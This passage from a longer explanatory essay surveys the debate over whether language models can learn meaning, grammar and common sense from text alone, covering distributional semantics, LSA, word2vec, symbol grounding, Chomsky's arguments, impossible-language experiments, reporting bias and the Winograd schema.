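Schmidhuber's work on agents relied on predicting what they would sense, while the later language models used text alone. GPT-3 learned a wide range of skills without any sensory input, which counts against the idea that sensory prediction had to come first. However, Schmidhuber's work on text compression shows that he also thought prediction was useful beyond the senses.

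World models have since become useful for physical tasks. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting hidden parts of it. It predicts a learned summary of those parts instead of every pixel. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it.

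These systems support Schmidhuber's view that an agent can plan better if it can predict the results of its actions. But text predictors acquired many general skills first, so these systems do not show that general intelligence requires this kind of training. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, where a model of sensory input is most likely to help, so the recent success of language-based agents on the index does not show that text is enough for everything.

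## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

The debate over whether meaning can be learned from text without the senses was for a long time about the meanings of words. Supporters of distributional semantics held that a learner can work out what a word means from the contexts it appears in. Critics replied that words need grounding, which is a connection to perception, action or the things they refer to.

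### Harris and Firth

Distributional semantics is usually traced to the linguists Zellig Harris in the United States and J. R. Firth in Britain. In a 1954 paper, Harris compared the words "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". The first two occur in almost the same contexts, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. A linguist could therefore find which words are close in meaning by studying a collection of texts. Harris knew that the method was imperfect. For example, "I bumped into a Pole", when spoken, can mean that the speaker met a Polish person or walked into a post.

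Most textbooks on language processing now quote Firth's 1957 line, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) points out that Firth was describing only one of several kinds of meaning. He thought a full account of meaning had to start from the situation in which people speak, including the objects around them, so he would probably have sided with the critics of text-only learning.

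Neither linguist predicted a machine that would learn from text alone. Firth was sceptical of mechanising linguistics, although he advised an early machine translation group. According to Brunila and LaViolette, most of the 1990s papers that turned the idea into working programs cited neither linguist. Much of their fame as founders came later, when researchers who already had successful programs looked for a theory.

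### Latent semantic analysis

One of those programs was latent semantic analysis, or LSA, which began as a way to search documents. It works in four steps.

1. Make a table with a row for each word and a column for each text, and fill in how often each word occurs in each text.
2. Replace each count with ln(1 + count), so that repeated uses add less and less. Then divide by the word's entropy across the texts. A word like "the" is spread over nearly all of them, so it has high entropy and its numbers shrink.
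3. Apply singular value decomposition, a standard technique in matrix algebra, to describe each word and each text with a short list of numbers, typically about 300. The technique chooses the dimensions that can rebuild the table with the smallest total squared error.
4. Compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

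The third step does most of the work. Suppose there are four short texts. Text 1 contains "oculist" and "eyesight", text 2 contains "eye-doctor" and "eyesight", and texts 3 and 4 both contain "guitar" and "song". Leaving out the weighting, an exact description of this table needs three dimensions. They correspond to how much a text is about eyes, how much it is about music, and which word it uses for the specialist. The last of these matters least. Dropping it and rebuilding the table from the other two changes four of the numbers:

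| Word | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oculist | 1 → ½ | 0 → ½ | 0 | 0 |
| eye-doctor | 0 → ½ | 1 → ½ | 0 | 0 |
| eyesight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| guitar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| song | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows for "oculist" and "eye-doctor" had a cosine of 0 and now have a cosine of 1. The two words never appear in the same text, but "eyesight" links them.

Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, applied LSA to 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students. Their table had a row for each of 60,768 distinct words and a column for the opening of each of 30,473 articles. They then tested LSA on 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, where the task is to pick which of four words is closest in meaning to a given word. LSA picked the word with the highest cosine to the given word and got 64.4% right. Applicants to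 American colleges from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 64.5%.

LSA's score depended heavily on the number of dimensions. After a correction for guessing, it was about 53% with 300 dimensions, but only 16% with the full table and 13% with two or three. Most of what LSA learned therefore came from combining evidence across texts, and simply counting which words occur together would not have captured it.

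Landauer and Dumais thought this could explain a puzzle about how children learn words. Older American schoolchildren learn 10 to 15 new words a day, mostly by reading, and they read about 50 paragraphs a day. But tests on the words in a passage show a gain of only about one word per 20 paragraphs, or 2.5 a day. Landauer and Dumais suggested that reading a paragraph also improves a child's knowledge of words that are not in it.

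To estimate how much LSA learns about a word from text that doesn't contain it, Landauer and Dumais replaced some test words with nonsense words in a chosen number of texts and varied how much other text LSA analysed. For a simulated 12-year-old, each paragraph added about 0.05 words to vocabulary through the words it contained and 0.15 through its effect on all the others. At 50 paragraphs a day, that makes 10 words a day. Landauer and Dumais fitted the formula behind this figure to encyclopedia articles and then applied it to children's reading, so the result shows that children could learn this way, but not that they do.

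They interpreted their results in two ways. The cautious interpretation was that ordinary text contains much of the information needed to pass a vocabulary test. The "more radical" one was that a similar mechanism might underlie all human knowledge. The experiments support the first much better than the second, because choosing synonyms is a small part of knowing what words mean.

Unlike a GPT model, LSA ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as identical. It finds which words tend to occur in the same passage and does not predict the next word. Landauer and Dumais were early to show how much a program could learn without seeing or hearing anything, but their method could not write sentences.

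### What word2vec changed

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced word2vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word by predicting words in text. One version predicts the words near a given word, and another predicts a word from those near it. After each attempt, the program adjusts the numbers slightly. Bengio and colleagues' 2003 neural network had also learned such lists by predicting words, but word2vec was much simpler and could train on billions of words.

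The results allowed a kind of arithmetic with words. If you take the numbers for "king", subtract those for "man" and add those for "woman", the closest word other than those three is often "queen". This went further than the word groups in Elman's small network, because it suggested that prediction could capture particular relations between words as well as general similarity.

The change from counting to predicting was smaller than it looked. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that one version of word2vec is mathematically close to compressing a large table of word pairs, much as LSA compresses a table of words and texts. Word2vec also gave each word a single list of numbers, so "bank" had the same list in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. A GPT model also starts with one list per token, but then revises it using the preceding text. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive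 Science describes large language models as a generalisation of distributional semantics that adds grammar and reasoning.

### The grounding objection

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside send in questions written in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, applies the rules by looking at the characters' shapes and sends back answers that nobody can tell from a native speaker's. He would still not understand a word, and he concluded that a computer running a program would not either.

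Harnad (1990) made a related argument in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. An English speaker would find it hard to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, though codebreakers have managed similar tasks by relying on their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language, because each definition would lead only to more meaningless symbols, in what he called a "merry-go-round".

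As a solution, Harnad proposed that a system could learn to pick out horses and stripes from what its senses detect, and attach the words "horse" and "stripes" to those abilities. It could then learn "zebra" from a description, as a horse with stripes, without having seen one. He thought neural networks were good candidates for learning the sensory part. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Searle's argument applies to neural networks as well as to programs that follow written rules, while Harnad aimed his own argument only at the rule-following programs.

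Searle's argument is about whether good answers require understanding, which no test score can decide. He assumes from the start that the room gives perfect answers, so he was not predicting what machines would fail to do. He could have made the same argument about GPT-4 even if it had answered every question correctly.

Harnad's argument is closer to something engineers can test, since it suggests that a learner with only text could never begin to learn what words mean. But it is also compatible with most words getting their meaning from other words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the chain of definitions is no longer endless once the learner knows enough of the defining words in some other way. Landauer and Dumais similarly accepted that words "must touch reality at least occasionally", but thought people could infer the great majority of what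 words refer to from language alone. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much a system can learn before any of its words are connected to the world.

### Newspapers, matchbooks and short table legs

In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, the psychologists Glenberg and Robertson (2000) made the stronger, testable claim that systems such as LSA cannot, even in principle, capture the meaning of new situations. In their theory, people understand a sentence by working out what the objects it mentions allow a body to do, which psychologists call the objects' affordances. For example, a chair affords sitting for a person but not for an elephant.

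In the first experiment, 24 students read 18 short stories. In one, Mike is walking into a freezing wind and needs to cover his face, but cannot afford a scarf. In different versions he buys a newspaper, a matchbook or a ski mask. The students rated from 1 to 7 how much sense each version made. When they gave these ratings before any others, the averages were 4.32 for usable but unusual objects like the newspaper, 1.31 for useless ones like the matchbook, and 6.10 for obvious ones like the ski mask. LSA gave the newspaper and matchbook types of sentence almost the same scores.

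A second experiment used each object in both a sensible and a foolish way, so that the students could not just be reacting to odd objects. They rated the sensible uses 5.34 on average and the foolish ones 2.25, while LSA again showed no difference. The third experiment used new verbs. In one story, Lori's table has a short leg and she notices some hardcover books before the sentence "She booked the leg." In another, she is looking for a textbook and bangs her leg on a chair before the same sentence. For sentences of this type, the students' paraphrases matched the intended meaning 96% of the time after the first kind of story and 13% after the second.

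These results are very good evidence that LSA lacks something people have, but weaker evidence that the missing thing is a body. LSA represents a sentence as the average of its words, so changing one word hardly affects the result, and Glenberg and Robertson deliberately chose sentences with similar LSA scores. A program that cannot use word order would probably fail such a test even if text contained all the information it needed.

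Burgess (2000), in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models*, replied that the comparison was unfair because the students had relevant experience and the models did not. He also said that LSA is a theory of how people store meanings, while the experiments tested how people process sentences. The second point is reasonable, but it concedes a major limitation, since a theory of stored meanings alone cannot explain how someone understands "She booked the leg."

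Landauer and Dumais had already suggested adding pictures to LSA's table, so that "rabbit" would be linked to scenes with rabbits in them. Glenberg and Robertson objected that somebody would first have to tell the program which pictures contained rabbits. This turned out to be less of an obstacle than it seemed, because people caption enormous numbers of pictures for their own purposes. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet.

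Another argument for learning from text is that text reflects the world because people write about the world. *What can language models tell us about human cognition?* (Connell and Lynott, 2024) gives the example of "summer" and "beach", which occur together because people go to the beach in summer. If this is true of enough words, a good predictor might learn a lot of the world's structure without perceiving it.

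### What text-trained models learned about the world

*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) repeated Glenberg and Robertson's test with modern language models. Only GPT-3 distinguished the usable objects from the useless ones, and it accounted for just a third of the effect on people's ratings. But Glenberg and Robertson had said that a system trained only on text could not succeed even in principle, and GPT-3 partly succeeded. That makes it more likely that LSA failed because it was a weak method, although text may still leave out some of what people know about objects.

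The clearest evidence that prediction can recover hidden structure comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on lists of legal Othello moves. The model was given only the names of squares, never the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a much smaller network to read the state of the board from the model's internal numbers, and it was right for about 98% of squares.

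Such a reading could be a coincidence that plays no part in the model's predictions. To check, Li and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers as if a disc had changed colour. The model's predicted moves changed too, mostly to ones that were legal on the altered board. The model was therefore using something like a board to predict moves.

The Othello result is evidence against the idea that a learner given only symbols can learn nothing about what they represent. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language, because an Othello board completely determines which moves are legal, whereas the world only loosely determines what people write. Harnad could also point out that the researchers, not the model, connected these numbers to discs.

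Researchers have found similar structure for colour and space. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how text-trained models represent colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours. The two matched significantly better than chance, so models can learn something from text about which colours look alike. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples that linked colour words to numerical colour codes, or direction words to positions on a simple grid. The model could often extend the pattern to words not in the examples. Landauer and Dumais expected something close to this. They thought a system that knew how words relate to each other could learn a lot from a few contacts with reality.

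In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could estimate the latitude and longitude of many places from the internal numbers that Llama 2 produced when it processed the places' names. A model can learn this information from text because writers mention neighbouring towns together and say which country a city is in. But finding the information inside a model does not prove that the model uses it. The Othello experiment is stronger evidence because it tested this by deliberately changing the model's internal numbers.

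Knowledge that depends on the body seems harder to learn from text. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of several language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how emotionally arousing a word's meaning is. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a sense like smell, or through actions with a body part like the foot. The models agreed well with people on the first kind, less well on the senses, and worst on bodily action.

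A supporter of grounding would expect this pattern, and it fits the modest results of Jones and colleagues. It can also be consistent with the findings on colour, since a text can show that orange lies between red and yellow without conveying how much people rely on smell when they think of a flower. One reason may be that writers leave out what every reader already knows from having a body. However, a model's ratings also depend on how well it interprets an unusual question, so some of the gap may come from the questionnaire.

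Even so, the lack of sensory knowledge seems to limit language models less in other areas than many critics expected, since GPT-3 learned a wide range of skills from text alone.

### What GPT-4's image input shows

GPT-4 scored the same on the bar exam with and without image input. This complicates the view, held by some people, that its ability to accept images was a sign that text had not been enough.

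The bar exam result doesn't prove the opposite either, because leaving images out of a test doesn't remove anything the model learned from images during training. GPT-3 is therefore better evidence than GPT-4 of what a model can learn from text alone.

It is equally hard to say how much the images helped. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on questions related to vision, but those models also differed from the text-only ones in other ways. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3 at judging what people can do with objects. In The Decoder's *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying*, Glenberg and Cameron Jones suggest the cause might be its size, its visual input or earlier exposure to similar questions. A fairer test would be to train two models of the same size on the same text and give images to only one.

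In 2023, Glenberg and Jones could still get GPT-4 to answer wrongly that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with its bottom cut off. The bulb would work better because it can be turned upside down and used as a bowl. They compare a model that learns from images to a child who learns about the world from television, which is easier than learning from the radio but gives the child no chance to handle anything. GPT-4's image input doesn't resolve this objection, because looking at a picture of a cup is very different from picking one up.

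Searle had considered a version of his room with a camera attached, and replied that the camera would only send in more symbols. By his argument, no form of image input could help a program understand. Harnad's view implies that images would matter a great deal. A network that learns to connect the word "horse" with pictures of horses is doing roughly what he proposed in 1990, although the GPT models learned to use thousands of words before they could take images as input.

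## Chomsky's case against statistical models of language

The critics who said that words need grounding were arguing about meaning, but Noam Chomsky, a linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued from the 1950s onwards that statistical models of language fail even at grammar. His case contains three independent claims, though people often treat it as one argument. The first is that models which choose each word from a short stretch of earlier words cannot capture English grammar. The second is that the probability of a sentence is not a useful idea. The third is that children hear too little language to learn its grammar without innate constraints.

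### The limits of word chains

In *Three Models for the Description of Language*, Chomsky (1956) asked whether a finite-state machine could produce all the grammatical sentences of English and nothing else. Such a machine has a fixed number of states and produces a word each time it moves between them. Its current state is its only memory. Shannon's n-gram models are finite-state machines whose state is the last few words.

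English is hard for a finite-state machine to model because some words depend on others that may be far away. "If" pairs with "then", "either" pairs with "or", and "the man who said that..." needs a singular verb. A whole sentence can fit between the two parts of each pair, and that sentence can contain another pair. In "If either the man who said that it would rain is arriving today or the trains are late, then we should wait", three dependencies are still open at the word "rain". Chomsky showed that m open dependencies require at least 2^m states, since each could have begun in at least two ways and the machine's state has to record which. Three need 8 states and 20 need about a million. English grammar sets no limit on m, so no fixed number of states is enough.

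Real sentences have limited lengths. Chomsky acknowledged that this would make a finite-state grammar possible, but said it would be "so complex as to be of little use or interest".

The computer scientist Peter Norvig discusses a simpler example in his essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (Norvig, 2011). In "She never, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment", the verb has to agree with "she" however many times the speaker repeats "ever". With enough repetitions, the subject falls outside the span of words that an n-gram model uses. Norvig accepts this argument but points out that it applies only to models based on chains of words. Other probabilistic models, such as those that assign probabilities to the branches of a sentence's tree structure, don't have this weakness.

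Strictly speaking, Chomsky's proof also covers GPT-2, since its context is limited to 1,024 tokens. There are about 10^4,814 possible contexts of that length, too many to store in any table. But GPT-2 calculates its predictions instead of looking them up, so it can treat a context it has never seen like similar ones from its training data. Chomsky was right about the models he described. His proof shows that a predictor with limited memory must fail on some sentences, but it doesn't show that these include the sentences people actually use.

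Chomsky also concluded more broadly that making the chains longer apparently offered "no significant approach to the problems of grammar". In a 1957 footnote, he added that a useful statistical account was not unthinkable, but that every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws. He was writing about what a grammar is, not forecasting what machines would be able to do.

### The probability of a sentence

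Chomsky's most famous example is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It is meaningless but grammatical, and English speakers read it aloud with the normal intonation of a sentence, whereas they read the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", like a list. In 1957 Chomsky argued that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would reject both for the same reason. In 1969 he went further and called the notion of the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless one". According to Norvig, the main argument was that a new sentence must have a probability of zero, although people produce new sentences all the time.

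Chomsky's argument holds only if a model gives zero probability to everything it has not seen. Statisticians had already published a way to avoid this in 1953. Such methods, known as smoothing, reserve some probability for unseen events. IBM's trigram model did this by averaging several estimates.

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, tested Chomsky's example directly. His model predicts each word from the previous one, but it does so through 16 hidden classes:

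p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

Here x is the previous word, y is the next one, and the sum runs over the classes c. The model learns the classes from unlabeled text by finding those that best predict it, and they may roughly separate nouns from adjectives, for example. It will give "green ideas" a reasonable probability even if the pair never appears in its training text, as long as many words like "green" appear before words like "ideas". It also has far fewer numbers to learn, about 320,000 with 16 classes and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, compared with 100 million for a full table of word pairs.

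Pereira's model, trained on newspaper text, rated Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the same words in reverse order. Norvig repeated the test with books published from 1800 to 1954, in case the newspapers had printed the sentence. His model was cruder and had no word classes, but it still rated the grammatical order about 10,000 times as probable.

Ordering one pair of sentences correctly doesn't show that a model has learned English grammar, since guessing would get the order right half the time. But Chomsky's claim covered every statistical model, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. The evidence against his 1969 statement is even stronger. Speech recognition and translation systems relied on sentence probabilities for decades, and the training of GPT models relies on them too.

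The weaker claim that probability and grammaticality are different things still holds. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" contains a common mistake, but it would probably be more likely in ordinary writing than the grammatical "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" if that sentence were not famous. Researchers therefore usually test a model's grammar by comparing two versions of a sentence that differ only in the relevant word. Norvig adds that grammar is partly a matter of degree. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, but he found "It quaked her bowels" in real use. Linguists still disagree about whether a theory of grammar could be based on probability. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues respond to one proposal for such a theory in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*.

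### Can a learner find the grammar from examples?

Chomsky's third claim is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) puts a child's exposure to language at no more than about ten million words a year. Most three-year-olds know fewer than a thousand words, yet their sentences largely follow the grammar of the language around them. Chomsky and his followers added that children don't get examples labelled as ungrammatical. Many rules would fit what a child has heard, so they concluded that children must be born with constraints that exclude most of the wrong ones.

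A theorem by E. M. Gold (1967) seemed to support this. In Gold's setting, a teacher picks one of a known set of languages and presents correct sentences from it, one after another. The learner guesses the language after each sentence, and succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer.

Suppose language 1 allows at most one "very" before "good", language 2 allows at most two, and so on. Another language allows any number.

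1. The teacher presents sentences from language 1 until the learner guesses language 1.
2. The teacher then adds "very very good" and continues until the learner guesses language 2.
3. The teacher carries on in the same way through languages 3, 4 and the rest.

If the learner gets stuck at some stage, it fails on that stage's language. If it never gets stuck, every sentence it has heard also belongs to the unlimited language, so it has failed to settle on that one. No learner can therefore be sure of learning every language in the set. Gold proved that the same holds when the set contains every language with a context-free grammar, a standard type of grammar that can nest phrases inside phrases.

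According to Norvig, Chomsky and others took this to mean that children need an innate "language organ". But Gold's result allows the teacher to choose misleading examples and requires the learner to be exactly right. In 1969 J. J. Horning showed that a learner can identify context-free grammars to within any chosen margin of error if they are probabilistic, meaning that each sentence has a certain chance of occurring. The absence of a sentence is then evidence. If a tenth of all sentences in a language contained "very very", the chance of hearing none in 100 independent sentences would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. A learner who has heard none can be fairly confident, without being told, that the language doesn't allow it.

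In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi extended the positive results to all computable languages, using an ideal learner similar to Solomonoff's predictor. Kodner and colleagues reply that this result is weaker than it seems. It assumes that a computable probability distribution generates the sentences, and Gold himself had proved a similar theorem after restricting the teacher. Chater and Vitányi's learner is also uncomputable, and they acknowledged that it was still unknown how quickly a real learner could succeed.

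Kodner and colleagues conclude that learning from limited data requires a restricted set of possible grammars. Pereira had accepted this in 2000, but he objected to assuming that the restriction must be specific to language, because a general preference for simpler patterns also restricts what a learner will conclude. This is the main point in dispute, and the theorems don't resolve it. They show that Gold's result does not prove the need for an innate grammar, but leave open whether children need one.

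Chomsky also argued that a child could not learn the values of a billion parameters in a childhood of 100 million seconds. Norvig answered that nobody expects a learner to set them one at a time. Training a GPT model adjusts all its parameters together, which supports Norvig's answer.

### Testing neural networks on agreement

By the 2010s, researchers could test what a network had learned about grammar from ordinary text. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) did this using subject-verb agreement in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", not the closer noun, "cabinet". They called a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it can draw the verb into the wrong form.

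The team collected about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and trained small LSTM networks on 9% of them. They trained some networks to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, and others to judge whether whole sentences were grammatical. They trained one only to predict the next word, then checked whether that network gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one.

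| What the network learned to do | Errors |
|---|---|
| Choose singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.5% |
| Choose singular or plural, seeing only the common nouns | 4.2% |
| Predict the next word | 6.78% |

All of these error rates look low because most sentences are easy. The subject is often right next to the verb, and even a network that was given only the nouns was right about 95% of the time. The methods differed more clearly on harder sentences. With four attractors between subject and verb, the network trained directly on agreement was wrong 17.6% of the time, while the next-word predictor did worse than chance.

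Linzen and colleagues then tested a far larger language model from Google, with about a billion parameters and trained on a billion words. On sentences with a single attractor, its error rate was 28.5%, compared with 32.6% for their own small predictor. They thought a lack of data was unlikely to explain the errors. They concluded that prediction alone was not enough to learn this kind of rule and that developers should add direct training on grammar.

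Linzen and colleagues' conclusion was reasonable given their evidence, but it was wrong about prediction in general. GPT-2 came out less than three years later. It had about as many parameters as Google's model, but it used a transformer design, was trained on far more text and was not explicitly taught grammar. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, reports that such models have few apparent problems with agreement. A variant of GPT-2 also scored nearly 90% on SyntaxGym, a collection of tests covering agreement, nested clauses and other constructions. Linzen and colleagues had noted that their result concerned one type of network and that stronger designs might do better.

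Kodner and colleagues are more sceptical of such tests, because neural networks can often use unintended clues to choose the right sentence without having learned the rule. The evidence on rarer constructions also conflicts. English speakers can ask "What did Mary eat?" but not "What did Mary eat bread and?", and linguists call the structures that block such questions islands. Piantadosi cites studies in which GPT models did well on islands. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, cite work that found the models' behaviour inconsistent with people's.

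### Do language models refute Chomsky?

At an MIT symposium in 2011, Chomsky complained that statistical researchers counted approximating "unanalyzed data" as success. Norvig responded in an essay, arguing that accurate description and insight have always developed together in science, and that the engineering success of statistical models was evidence, though not proof, that they had got something right about language.

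Piantadosi made a much stronger case in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The abstract of Piantadosi's preprint claimed that language models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". He argues that linguists in Chomsky's tradition had called for a long list of innate principles, such as rules for what a pronoun can refer to, and that developers built none of them into the models. He also considers a trained model to be a theory of language. A physicist who is unsure whether gravity weakens with distance or with distance squared could combine both in one equation:

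F = α/r + (1 − α)/r²

Finding the α that best fits the measurements then means choosing between the theories. Piantadosi says that training a language model is likewise a search through an enormous space of possible theories of language.

Kodner and colleagues compare this to learning how birds fly by studying aeroplanes. They say that a scientific theory must give an explanation people can interpret, and that researchers need a separate theory of human language even to decide what to test a model on. They also deny that the models are blank slates. They cite an experiment that trained networks of different designs on a small data set that fitted two rules. Transformers tended to follow the rule based on nested structure, while some other networks tended to follow the one based on word order.

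In another reply, the linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir argue that language models, unlike people, don't distinguish what is likely from what is correct, or competence (what a speaker knows) from performance (what the speaker manages to do at a given moment). For example, people often stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" but can work it out given time.

Piantadosi has the better argument about what can be learned from data. A network with no built-in grammar rules can learn fluent English by predicting text, which many linguists had thought impossible. His critics are right that this doesn't show how children learn language. He concedes that the models train on at least a few thousand times as many words as a child hears, though he predicts that smaller amounts will be enough. Whether models learn as children do matters for explaining human language, even if it doesn't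 matter for building a machine that writes good English.

### Impossible languages

Chomsky responded to ChatGPT by arguing that a system that can learn anything has no explanatory value. In a 2023 newspaper article, he and two co-authors wrote that such models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Linguists call a language impossible if no child could learn it naturally. An example is a language in which speakers mark a verb by placing a marker a fixed number of words after it. If a language model learns such languages as easily as English, it can't explain why human languages lack such rules.

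Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They made altered versions of English text and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each one. Some versions shuffled the words of every sentence, either at random or into a fixed order that depended on the sentence's length. Others reversed all or part of each sentence. In a third group, the counting languages, a marker showing whether the verb was singular or plural came four words or four tokens after the verb instead of directly after it.

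The models learned normal English, or the closest equivalent, more easily in every comparison. The randomly shuffled languages were the hardest to learn. The reversed languages were much closer to English in difficulty, and the overall differences for the counting languages were very small. A more precise test measured how well each model predicted the verb markers themselves. The models did best when the markers came directly after the verb, but they also learned the counting rules fairly well. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT models more easily learn languages in which words that help predict each other are close together, and that people may too.

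Ziv and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, with some different alterations. In most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version about as easily as the real one, and sometimes more easily. The real languages also differed from one another more than each differed from its own impossible versions. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), however, again found a difference in how well models learn real and impossible languages.

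Some critics question what these experiments measure. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that the hardest languages are just more complex or random. This is a good objection, because shuffling words at random destroys information that any predictor would need. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that linguists have no solid theory of which languages are impossible, so any ranking of them is arbitrary. In a paper cited by *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025), the linguist Tim Hunter objects that Kallini and colleagues never compared impossible languages with ones based on phrases. Even in their normal version, a model could place the marker by looking for the verb, without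 knowing how the sentence divides into phrases.

The fairest tests use languages that are as regular as English but organised in a way no human language is. In these tests, the models' preference for real languages was small in the first study and mostly absent in the second. Chomsky's absolute claim is too strong, since the models learn some patterns more easily than others, but nobody has shown that they share the particular preferences that shape human languages. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) objects that even a clear preference might mean little, because developers have spent years choosing designs that learn human languages well. A predictor that could also learn impossible languages would be a poor model of a child, but that ability would not make it worse at English.

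Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who both worked on the first study, think linguists should neither dismiss language models nor abandon their own theories of grammatical structure, as they explain in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to the article's 25 commentaries, they describe a mistake they call the "String Statistics Strawman", the assumption that language models can't acquire grammar because they learn statistics from text, as n-gram models did. Chomsky's 1956 proof doesn't support that assumption, because it was about what a machine can remember.

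## Is common sense missing from written text?

Chomsky's objections were about grammar, but researchers who wanted computers to learn facts by reading worried that people rarely write down what everyone already knows. A program could then learn perfect English and still lack basic knowledge of ordinary life.

1. People leave out what they expect others to know.
2. Text therefore gives a misleading picture of what is normal and how often things happen.
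3. A program that learns only from text will have the same gaps and distortions.

### What people leave out

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between the world and what people write about it. Their argument starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as their listeners need but no more. People don't say "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because the second half is obvious. People also prefer to write about things that interest them.

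To support the second step, Gordon and Van Durme counted words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". People mentioned a person's head about a thousand times as often as a gallbladder, although nearly everyone has both.

Their figures for accidents allow a more direct comparison between text and the world:

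| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in the text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | About 7,300 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because people also write about crashes in other years and countries, but the differences are so large that this hardly matters. Anyone who judged the danger of travel by these mentions would greatly overestimate the risk of flying.

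Gordon and Van Durme also thought that some knowledge almost never appears in text, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. People either are born knowing such things or learn them before they can talk.

They were more cautious about the third step. "At worst", they wrote, reporting bias might limit how much human knowledge a program can learn from text. They invited other researchers to show that it was not a real problem. This was more a warning than a forecast, but researchers could test it.

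### Cyc and knowledge entered by hand

If text leaves out common sense, people could type it in instead. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to do this. His staff wrote everyday facts and rules in a formal language so that a program could combine them and draw conclusions.

Lenat thought text was useful, but he and his colleague Edward Feigenbaum expected a program to need a large store of hand-coded knowledge before it could learn more quickly by reading. The GPT models learned from text without this first stage, so Lenat and Feigenbaum were wrong that a program needs it.

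Entering facts by hand didn't remove reporting bias either. Gordon and Van Durme repeat Lenat's story that Cyc inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous. Its builders had thought to include only famous people from that period.

### A test meant to defeat word statistics

In a 2011 paper, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that a program was not supposed to be able to pass just by counting which words occur together. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) set out an expanded version in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. The test uses pairs of sentences like these:

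- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The question is what "it" refers to, and the answer is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People answer without noticing any ambiguity, apparently because they know that a thing must be smaller than a container to fit inside it.

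Changing a single word reverses the answer, so many shortcuts fail. A program that always chose the first noun, or the noun closest to the pronoun, would get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, and so would score 50%, the same as guessing.

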